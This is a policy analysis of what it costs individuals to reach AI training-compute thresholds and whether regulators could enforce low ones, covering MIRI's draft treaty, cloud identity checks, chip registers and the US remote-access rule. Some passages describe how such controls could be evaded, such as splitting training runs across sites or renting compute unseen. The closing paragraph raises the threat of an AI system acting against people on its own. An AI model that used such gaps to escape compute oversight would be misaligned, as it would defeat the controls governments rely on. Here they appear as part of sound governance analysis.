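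## 2026: what it would cost an individual to reach each threshold

A compute threshold is a fixed number of operations, so the cost of reaching it depends only on how many operations a dollar buys. The table shows the cost of reaching five possible thresholds. The EU considered 10²² FLOP in a draft, then settled on 10²³ for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. California, New York and Illinois chose 10²⁶. The table also includes 10²⁴ as a midpoint, although none of these laws uses it.

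The first price column uses CloverLM's cost per operation. *Speedrunning GPT3* puts CloverLM's total cost at $5,600 to $10,000, which works out to between 0.75 and 1.35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The second price column assumes ordinary H100 rental at $3 an hour and 40% utilization, which gives about 0.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost at CloverLM's rate | Cost on rented H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
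|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | $7,500 to $13,000 | $21,000 | 3 |
| 10²³ | $75,000 to $130,000 | $210,000 | 30 |
| 10²⁴ | $750,000 to $1.3 million | $2.1 million | 300 |
| 10²⁵ | $7.5 million to $13 million | $21 million | 3,000 |
| 10²⁶ | $75 million to $130 million | $210 million | 30,000 |

At CloverLM's rate, then, 10²² FLOP costs roughly $10,000, and each later row costs ten times as much as the one before.

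The 10²³ row uses an H100's peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 1.43 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so 10²³ operations take 70,000 GPU-hours and cost $210,000. CloverLM took 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Since 10²³ is 13.3 times that, multiplying $5,600 and $10,000 by 13.3 gives $75,000 and $133,000.

The H100 figure agrees with an older estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) that 10²³ FLOP corresponded to training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Utilization is the least certain input. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes between 20% and 60% for H100s, which would put the cost between $140,000 and $420,000.

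### Rental prices at the end of 2026

By late November 2026, a person could probably no longer rent B300s for the $3.50 to $6.25 an hour that CloverLM's costs imply. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. At that price, CloverLM's 1,600 GPU-hours would cost about $17,400, and 10²² FLOP would cost $23,000, slightly more than on H100s.

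The H100 column is therefore the better guide for someone starting a run in December 2026. The same article put the H100 at $2.95 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that one index of actual transactions averaged $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found prices from $1.49 to $6.98 across more than 15 providers.

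B300 prices may fall again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of Nvidia's advanced chips. But the H200's price rose 14.7% in the last week of November.

### Why large runs depart from the table

The cost in each row of the table is exactly ten times the cost in the row above because the calculation assumes that a thousand chips work as efficiently as one. That is reasonable for 10²² FLOP, because a single rented server with eight H100s could finish the run in about five weeks, and one with eight B300s could do it in 11 days at CloverLM's speed. The H100 server would need a year for 10²³ FLOP and a century for 10²⁵, so reaching the higher thresholds requires many servers working together.

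Chips lose time when they share results across a network. Luo and colleagues saw this when they went from 24 gaming cards to 96 partway through training Puro-2B. Each card's typical speed fell from 238 trillion to 192 trillion operations per second, which made the same arithmetic 24% more expensive. They had already modified Nvidia's driver software so that cards could exchange data more directly, and in one test this more than doubled the speed at which 24 cards combined their results. Data-centre chips have faster connections than gaming cards and should lose less, but their owners also have to pay for the network.

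Larger clusters also break down more often. One or two of BLOOM's 384 chips failed each week. At the same rate, a cluster of 3,000 chips would have 8 to 16 failures a week, and a cluster of 30,000 would have one every hour or two. A single failure can halt the whole run, because every chip normally has to finish its share of a step before the next step begins. A person working alone can't handle failures around the clock, which Meta hired engineers to do for OPT-175B.

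A customer can often rent one server by the hour, but someone who needs hundreds of linked chips for three months usually has to reserve them, and reservations can be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports surge pricing in the rental market. IntuitionLabs lists Amazon's reserved blocks of H100s at $5.97 per GPU-hour, paid in advance. At that rate, which is twice the price in the table, 10²³ FLOP would cost $420,000 and 10²⁵ FLOP would cost $42 million.

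CloverLM's rate is especially doubtful for the bottom rows because it depends on 4-bit training. Nvidia tested this method by training a model on 10 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's upper threshold.

The table is most accurate for the small runs that individuals can afford. For a large run, an individual would probably pay more than the table shows, while a large company might pay less, since owning chips has typically cost about half as much as renting them.

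### What each budget reaches

The lower figure in each range below is for rented H100s, and the higher one is for CloverLM's spot price.

| Budget | FLOP it buys | Thresholds within reach | Possible legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (a hobbyist) | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²¹ | None | None |
| $10,000 (a committed individual) | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²² | 10²², at the spot price only | None |
| $100,000 (a wealthy person or a group) | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²³ | 10²², and 10²³ at the spot price only | The EU's duties for general-purpose models, if the run passes 10²³ |
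| $1 million (the same, with more money) | 0.5 to 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³, and 10²⁴ at the spot price only | The EU's duties for general-purpose models |

Someone with $10,000 can barely reach 10²² FLOP, even at favorable prices, and no law applies at that scale. A wealthy person who passes 10²³ FLOP has legal duties only if the model enters the EU market as part of a business.

A person who modifies an existing model could become subject to those duties for less money. If the original model's compute is unknown, the EU's threshold for the extra training is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Reaching it costs between $25,000 and $70,000, less than any other compute threshold in current law.

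An individual would have to spend $7.5 million to $21 million to train a model large enough that they must notify the European Commission of its systemic risk. Reaching the threshold for the lighter American duties would cost $75 million to $210 million, and the main American duties also depend on annual revenue.

### How long a threshold stays out of reach

A threshold that is too expensive today will become affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper. Suppose the compute a dollar buys grows by the same factor, *g*, every year. After *t* years the cost has fallen to the present cost divided by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. Setting that equal to the person's budget and solving for *t* gives:

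**years = ln(cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly gain in compute per dollar)**

At a round $10 million, 10²⁵ FLOP costs 1,000 times a budget of $10,000. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it grows 1.41-fold a year, and the cost would fall to $10,000 in about ln(1,000)/ln(1.41) = 6.91/0.347 = 20 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At the 1.5-fold to 1.6-fold yearly growth seen since 2020, it would take 15 to 17 years.

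The next table applies the formula to a budget of $10,000. It also includes a slower rate of 1.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's middle projection for growth in chip performance per dollar of purchase price.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost now | Wait at 1.6-fold a year | Wait if compute per dollar doubles every two years | Wait at 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $100,000 | 5 years | 7 years | 9 years |
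| 10²⁴ | $1 million | 10 years | 13 years | 18 years |
| 10²⁵ | $10 million | 15 years | 20 years | 26 years |
| 10²⁶ | $100 million | 20 years | 27 years | 35 years |

If reaching a threshold costs twice as much as the table assumes, the wait grows by only one and a half to two and a half years. The yearly gain affects the wait much more than the starting price does, and it is hard to predict. H100s rented for about $3 an hour in November 2026, as they had a year earlier. If rental prices per operation stayed that flat, the individual would never reach 10²⁵ FLOP. One year is too short to establish a trend, but the limit on smaller number formats also suggests slower gains.

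A group that can raise $1 million could afford 10²⁵ FLOP once the price falls tenfold, which would take five to nine years at these rates. It might then have to notify the European Commission in the first half of the 2030s, long before a person with $10,000 would.

Better algorithms do not shorten these waits, but in the meantime they will keep improving the models that fit beneath each threshold.

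### What fits beneath each threshold

| Training compute (FLOP) | Examples |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | nanochat's match for GPT-2 (4 × 10¹⁹), AlphaFold (10²⁰), CloverLM (7.5 × 10²¹) |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Puro-2B (1.7 × 10²²), GPT-NeoX-20B (5.7 × 10²²), LLaMA-13B (7.8 × 10²²) |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | MPT-30B (1.9 × 10²³), GPT-3 (3.1 × 10²³), LLaMA's largest model (5.5 × 10²³) |
| 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴) |
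| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵), Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10²⁵) |
| Above 10²⁶ | Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) |

The EU's lower threshold is too high to cover the cheapest models that match some of GPT-3's scores. To cover CloverLM, lawmakers would have to set a threshold of about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which costs $5,000 to $15,000 to reach. If the compute needed for CloverLM's scores keeps falling by a factor of 1.9 a year, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP by mid-2028.

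A threshold that low would cover a lot of ordinary research. Puro-2B came from a university and GPT-NeoX-20B from volunteers, and both took more compute than CloverLM. One project can also produce several models above the threshold. Luo and colleagues released ten versions of Puro-2B, and even the version they priced at $4,400 took about 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

A threshold low enough to cover CloverLM would also cover open research models with published training recipes. Luo and colleagues estimate that repeating the training of OLMoE-1B-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, would cost $200,000, and that repeating the training of Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B would cost $719,000. On rented H100s, those sums buy roughly 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Both models would be far above the threshold, although neither is near the frontier.

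### How many models exceed each threshold

Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of AI models, with more than 3,600 entries. By about mid-2025, it had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, all from companies. It thought another 22 were below that level but could not be sure. It estimated that two of the 33 used more than 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

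Many of these figures are rough because developers often keep their training compute secret. For some language models, Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Two forecasts extend the counts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assume that 40% of it goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance and the length of the run. It then estimates how many models will be released and how much less compute each will use than the largest.

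| Threshold (FLOP) | Known models, mid-2025 | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | about 1,000 (extrapolated) | – | – |
| 10²³ | at least 324 | nearly 800 (extrapolated) | – |
| 10²⁴ | about 100 (interpolated) | – | – |
| 10²⁵ | 33 | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ | 2 | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The forecasts for the top two thresholds are Kumar and Manning's, with 90% ranges in brackets. Epoch AI's middle forecast for 10²⁶ is similar for the start of 2027, at about 30 models, but it reaches 80 by 2028, about a year earlier than theirs. Both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement for 2027 is weaker evidence than it seems. Kumar and Manning report that their method's ranges contain every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those years, so this was not a hard test.

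A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models than a fixed one. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. A threshold set at a tenth of Grok-3's training compute would be 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost $35 million to $100 million to reach.

The count for 10²³ is less complete, but it has grown quickly. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 models above that threshold and listed another 86 as possible. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 likely to be above it, nearly double the combined figure from 14 months earlier. The same rate of growth would give nearly 800 by December 2026. Some of the recorded increase may come from better searching rather than new models.

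Nobody has a reliable count of models for the 10²² FLOP threshold. Both forecasts include only notable models, which are those that are widely cited, popular, expensive, historically important or the best at some task. Kumar and Manning warn that a model of about 10²² FLOP released in 2023 was unlikely to count as notable. Even at 10²³ FLOP, fewer than half of the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of were notable.

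The table's figures of 100 and 1,000 come from a simple calculation. In mid-2025 there were about ten times as many known models above 10²³ FLOP as above 10²⁵, so each tenfold drop in the threshold roughly tripled the count. Continuing that pattern down to 10²² gives about 1,000 models. The true number is probably higher, because a student who trains a model on one rented server may never publish it, or may upload it without saying how much compute it took.

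## Whether a threshold low enough to reach individuals could be enforced

A training run of 10²² FLOP costs roughly $7,500 to $21,000, which an individual could afford, and no law in force applies to a run that small. The most detailed proposal that would apply to one is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group.

### MIRI's draft treaty

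*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work worldwide on AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the treaty, check on each other and press other countries to join. The halt is needed, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), because a catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds such AI with present methods.

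The draft sorts training runs by compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A full-size copy of GPT-3 would be legal with approval.

Approval would be hard to get. Before the run began, the developer's government would have to give the treaty's technical body the training code, access to all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China would visit the site, and either country could refuse approval. The developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training, and could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

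The draft would also require a government to declare any group of linked chips with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, keep it in a monitored facility and let inspectors in.

Scher and colleagues call their thresholds best guesses that need more study. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. They chose low thresholds because setting them too high could be disastrous. The ban starts slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have appeared harmless so far. The technical body could watch training runs between the two thresholds to learn how fast algorithms were improving despite the treaty, and lower the thresholds if necessary.

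Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit these thresholds. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They accept that people could cross the lower threshold on undeclared chips, but think crossing the higher one would be impractical.

The draft's limits are also meant to leave hobbyists alone. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. A hobbyist would not perform 10²² operations by accident either. But anyone can rent the GPUs, and at $3 per GPU-hour, 16 H100s cost about $8,400 for 7.3 days. The draft treats any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, and that would include one person's run on rented GPUs.

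### CloverLM and Puro-2B under the treaty

Training CloverLM took 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a quarter below the monitored threshold, so its developers would not have needed approval. The model's 4-bit operations would count in full because the draft gives no discount for low precision. Training on another 100 billion tokens would have taken less than three more days on the same server and put the model over the threshold.

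The server, however, would exceed the treaty's hardware limit. Its eight B300s, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, are together as fast as 18 H100s. They also have about 2.3 terabytes of memory, against a limit of 1.28. The treaty would therefore not restrict the CloverLM training run itself, but it would require the server to be in a monitored facility.

Puro-2B took 1.68 × 10²² FLOP to train and would have needed approval, as would the $4,400 version. The 24 gaming cards that Luo and colleagues used in the first phase are about as fast as five H100s, which is below the chip limit. The 96 cards used in the second phase are as fast as 20 H100s, which exceeds it. American and Chinese inspectors would have had to approve a model that scored below Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba already lets anyone download.

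The approved list could have caused more trouble than the inspection. The list covers optimizers, and Luo and colleagues used a new one, MuonH. They also published a cheaper way to train models, and the treaty restricts research into more efficient training if that research could advance AI towards superintelligence. A university group might therefore have needed permission for its experiments as well as the final run.

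### Why the thresholds would have to keep falling

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better algorithms would undermine any fixed limit on chips. They cite evidence that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to monitor clusters a third as large as the year before to keep the same protection.

At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to the speed of a single RTX 5090, the gaming card used for Puro-2B, in about four years. At CloverLM's slower rate of 1.9-fold a year, it would take just under seven years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

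The compute needed to train a model could also fall suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, cut it 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments could foresee a steady decline, but might get no warning of another jump like that.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and suggest interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers. This would keep a low threshold useful for longer, but it would seriously harm academic freedom. Monitoring researchers would also be less effective if AI systems did the research, and AI agents have already found some of the changes that made nanochat, Karpathy's small chatbot project, cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI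 can automate much of its own development, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be more invasive.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

Someone who rents eight H100s for a week can perform about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations at 40% utilization. Eight B300s running at CloverLM's speed can perform 6.3 × 10²¹ in the same time. The cloud company's billing records show the rental, but not whether the customer used it to train a language model, run an existing one or simulate the weather.

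Governments could adopt know-your-customer rules, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required such checks only for customers who used enough computing to train a model the bill covered. Its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is 16,000 times what eight B300s can do in a week and 52,000 times what eight H100s can.

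The US Commerce Department also proposed identity checks in 2024. In the Hyperdimensional article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes the proposed rule as aimed at large models with "potential capabilities" that could help malicious hackers. Ball asked how a cloud company could know what a model might do before anyone had trained it, and expected the department to settle on a compute threshold. It is unclear whether the department finalised the rule. The rule's reporting requirements stemmed from an executive order by President Biden that ended in January 2025.

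Identity checks have since appeared in American export controls. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a company seeking a licence to export certain AI chips to China must show that the recipient will screen remote users. It must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. This requirement could bring a small customer to the government's attention because of their location, regardless of how much training they do.

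To enforce a threshold of 10²² FLOP, cloud companies would need to add up each customer's use over several weeks and share their records with one another or with a regulator. Someone would then have to work out which customers were training models. Even then, a one-week rental of eight chips would not break the rule, because it falls short of 10²² FLOP.

Customers could no longer rent computing without a record of who they were and how much they used. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors could also read the training data of customers above the threshold. The draft requires inspectors to log their access and forbids them to remove data or storage devices from the site. Scher and colleagues say health records, trade secrets and bank data need this protection. A hospital or company might still refuse to show such records to two governments, and the technical body could then deny it permission to train.

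The number of inspections would also be a problem. Inspectors from two countries would have to approve each new run above 10²² FLOP, and perhaps 1,000 known models had already been trained with more compute than that by mid-2025.

### A register of chips

MIRI's draft would require each government to register all its large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the number and type of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

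Enforcing a threshold is practical for large clusters, because few companies make advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their own limit of 16 is well below 100, and they say it may have to drop to 8.

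A register of large servers would include one with eight B300s but not one with eight H100s, which would be too small. It would not show who had rented a server or why. To check whether a customer was training a model or only running one, inspectors would need a way to tell from the chips themselves. Chip makers could eventually build this into the hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for a version that could resist tampering by a capable government, and had seen little progress towards one.

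Under the draft, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100's worth of computing, which is nearly five RTX 5090s. They would not have to register single chips. Scher and colleagues considered tracking every chip as fast as an H100, but expected few to be unaccounted for once governments had counted the large clusters. To catch something like Puro-2B, a register would have to include gaming cards, so governments would be recording what people had in their home computers, even though most of those people would never train a language model.

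### The American remote-access rule

The United States adopted a rule on rented computing on 19 November 2026. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued it. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that those controls did not cover cloud computing, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip export limits.

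Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. One H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s.

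This threshold limits computing speed, not the total number of operations. A customer using 758 H100s at 40% utilization would reach 10²² FLOP in about nine hours and could train a full-size copy of GPT-3 in 12 days. The rule is meant to restrict much larger projects.

The table shows how an eight-chip rental for a week compares with each trigger.

| Measure | Trigger | Eight H100s, as a share of the trigger | Eight B300s, as a share of the trigger |
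|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's monitored threshold | 10²² FLOP | 19% | 63% |
| MIRI's chip limit | 16 H100s | 50% | 114% |
| SB 1047's identity checks (vetoed) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.002% | 0.006% |
| US remote-access rule | 758 H100s | 1% | At least 2% |

Only MIRI's chip limit would cover either rental, and it would apply to the server rather than the customer. The American rule applies to companies and sets a high threshold, so it barely affects individuals' privacy but also does nothing to enforce a low threshold.

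### Training across many sites

Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that compute thresholds will weaken further if developers can divide one training run among many data centres. An identity check based on the computing used at each site would miss a large run if each site's share was small. Ball did not expect the leading companies to abuse this, but thought others might.

Ball's argument rests mainly on the incentives to spread training across sites. Large companies want to combine data centres because no single place can easily supply enough electricity. Universities want to pool the few hundred chips each has, and Chinese developers want to make the most of a limited supply of chips. With so many groups working on the problem, Ball expected progress, but did not know how much. It was unclear in 2024 whether training could be divided among different companies' data centres or different types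 of chip, or how far apart the sites could be. Ball thought it unlikely that millions of people would ever train a model together on their home computers.

Measurements from Puro-2B show why it is hard to train a model on chips that are far apart. In ordinary training, every group of chips that holds a copy of the model must exchange its proposed corrections with the others at each step. For 2 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is about 4 gigabytes. Luo and colleagues processed 6.3 million tokens per step, which took about four seconds on 96 cards. Sending the corrections once over a fast home connection of one gigabit per second would take 32 seconds, or about 47 minutes for a model with 175 billion parameters.

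Communication was a bottleneck even inside one data centre. Luo and colleagues combined results at 27 gigabytes per second among eight cards in one server, but at only 20 gigabytes per second among 24 cards in three servers. MIRI's draft uses the same obstacle to define a cluster, counting separate machines as linked if the connection between them exceeds 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

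These limits apply to training in which the sites exchange everything at every step. Google DeepMind and others have studied methods that need less communication, so the obstacle may shrink. Lawmakers can count computing across sites. The remote-access rule adds together the computing from linked data centres, and MIRI's draft includes any chips networked to work on the same task. Such definitions remove the legal gap, though regulators would still need records from every site.

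Training across many sites is a bigger problem for thresholds of 10²⁴ FLOP and above than for one low enough to reach individuals. CloverLM's developers needed only one server, and a person with $10,000 cannot afford a run large enough to be worth splitting across sites.

### Open-weight models

Another objection to a low threshold is that training is the wrong thing to monitor. A person who wanted a capable model for a harmful purpose would have little reason to spend $10,000 training a rough match for GPT-3 when they could download a far better model for free. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both open-weight, and Scher and colleagues estimate that they were trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 13 and 16 times as much as GPT-3.

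In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues write that developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Since many of these models are freely available, the researchers think it is impossible to stop people using them. They would instead ban further training above 10²³ FLOP, to prevent large improvements.

That ban would still permit a lot of training. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of the compute used to train the original model, which for DeepSeek-R1 would be 4 × 10²² FLOP. A developer would need approval to use that much but would not break the ban. Anyone who used less than 10²² FLOP, which costs about $10,000, would not need approval.

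Scher and colleagues reasonably reply that the low threshold is meant to guard against future methods. They fear that better algorithms will one day allow someone to train a dangerous model with 10²² FLOP. By then it would be too late to start looking for the chips, and if someone released the model, governments could not recall it. They do not claim that a model like GPT-3, or any model trained with 10²² FLOP, is dangerous yet.

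At the threefold yearly rate of progress in training methods that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 achieves as much as a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have with the methods of August 2025. DeepSeek-R1 took roughly that larger amount of compute to train. The researchers had set the ban just below the strongest models of the time to leave a safety margin, and most of that margin is probably gone.

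The reply justifies a low threshold only as part of the whole treaty. If governments adopted the threshold alone, algorithms would keep improving, and the models it was meant to restrict could soon be trained with less compute than it allows. A single country acting alone would gain even less, because developers elsewhere could train and release the same models. The case also depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would justify the burden. Someone who mainly fears fraud or ordinary hacking would gain little from a rule that doesn't cover the models criminals can already download.

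### Rules for companies, releases and misuse

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. The law would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

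Some argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, and through more computing time for each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, but almost certainly took too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it. Work done after the main training run used to take about 1% of the total compute, but by 2025 industry observers put its share at 10% to 20%.

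Compute is also becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a regulated model to discover a much more efficient training method, then uses that method to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the rules for the old model also apply to the new one. They would face the same question about the next model, and about methods that people and AI had found together.

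Unlike the revenue test in the three American state laws, a spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales, but neither test covers an individual. Rules for companies could still affect individuals indirectly, because cheap training depends on methods and data that larger developers have released. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that regulators could look at how a company protects new algorithmic secrets. If a company kept a dangerous discovery secret, hobbyists would get it later, but there would also be less open research of the kind that made CloverLM possible.

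A rule that applies at release could reach individuals without anyone monitoring their computing. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, because its duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market. Regulators can see a public release, and the sites that host models could help enforce the rule. A release rule leaves private experiments alone, but it also has no effect on someone who trains a dangerous model and keeps it private. The rule has to work before publication, because people can copy a model within hours of its release.

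Laws against **misuse** apply whatever model a person uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that fraud is already illegal, and they warn that new rules for particular uses can burden ordinary customers and discourage them from adopting AI. For an individual with a downloaded model, misuse laws are the most relevant because they do not depend on training. Their weakness is that they usually take effect after the harm, which is tolerable for fraud but not for a pandemic.

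### RAND's model of falling costs

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, offers an economic model for comparing these choices. The model applies to any system that tries to keep a dangerous ability away from people who might abuse it. It builds on an idea similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2023 argument that falling costs would defeat licensing.

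In the model, each person or group wants an AI ability if its value to them exceeds the cost of getting it. After a leading company has shown that the ability is possible, that cost falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more people want it. The authorities are willing to let only some of them have it and must stop the rest. As the number they must stop grows, enforcement costs more and may eventually cost more than the authorities can sustain, so controls can weaken even if policy stays the same.

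Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost, which discourages people for whom the ability was only just worth buying. Sytsma concludes that this buys time but may not contain the ability permanently. A simple calculation shows how much time. If controls multiply the cost by *k*, and the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, then:

**years gained = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)**

The price of roughly matching GPT-3 on four tests fell about 2.8-fold a year between 2020 and 2026. If the price of a similar ability fell at that rate, controls that tripled it would delay buyers by 1.1 years, and a tenfold increase would delay them by 2.2 years. An identity check that took an hour of paperwork would hardly delay anyone, unless the regulator used it to refuse customers.

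The authorities can gain more time by choosing methods whose cost grows slowly as more people train models. MIRI's plan includes monitoring chip factories, which costs about the same however many people there are, because there are few factories. But it also includes sending inspectors to every run above 10²² FLOP, which costs more with each new run. By this reasoning, the low training threshold is the part of the treaty most likely to become unaffordable.

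Sytsma recommends using the time to guard whatever else an attacker needs, since governments may still be able to control those things after losing control of the models. For example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that DNA makers screen their orders. This approach works less well for hacking, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and a target.

Scher and colleagues think such defences would not be enough. Even if engineers could eventually secure every important computer system, attackers might have capable AI first. They also expect AI to make possible at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. They worry most about an AI system that acts against people on its own, and they see no safe way to deal with one after someone has built it.
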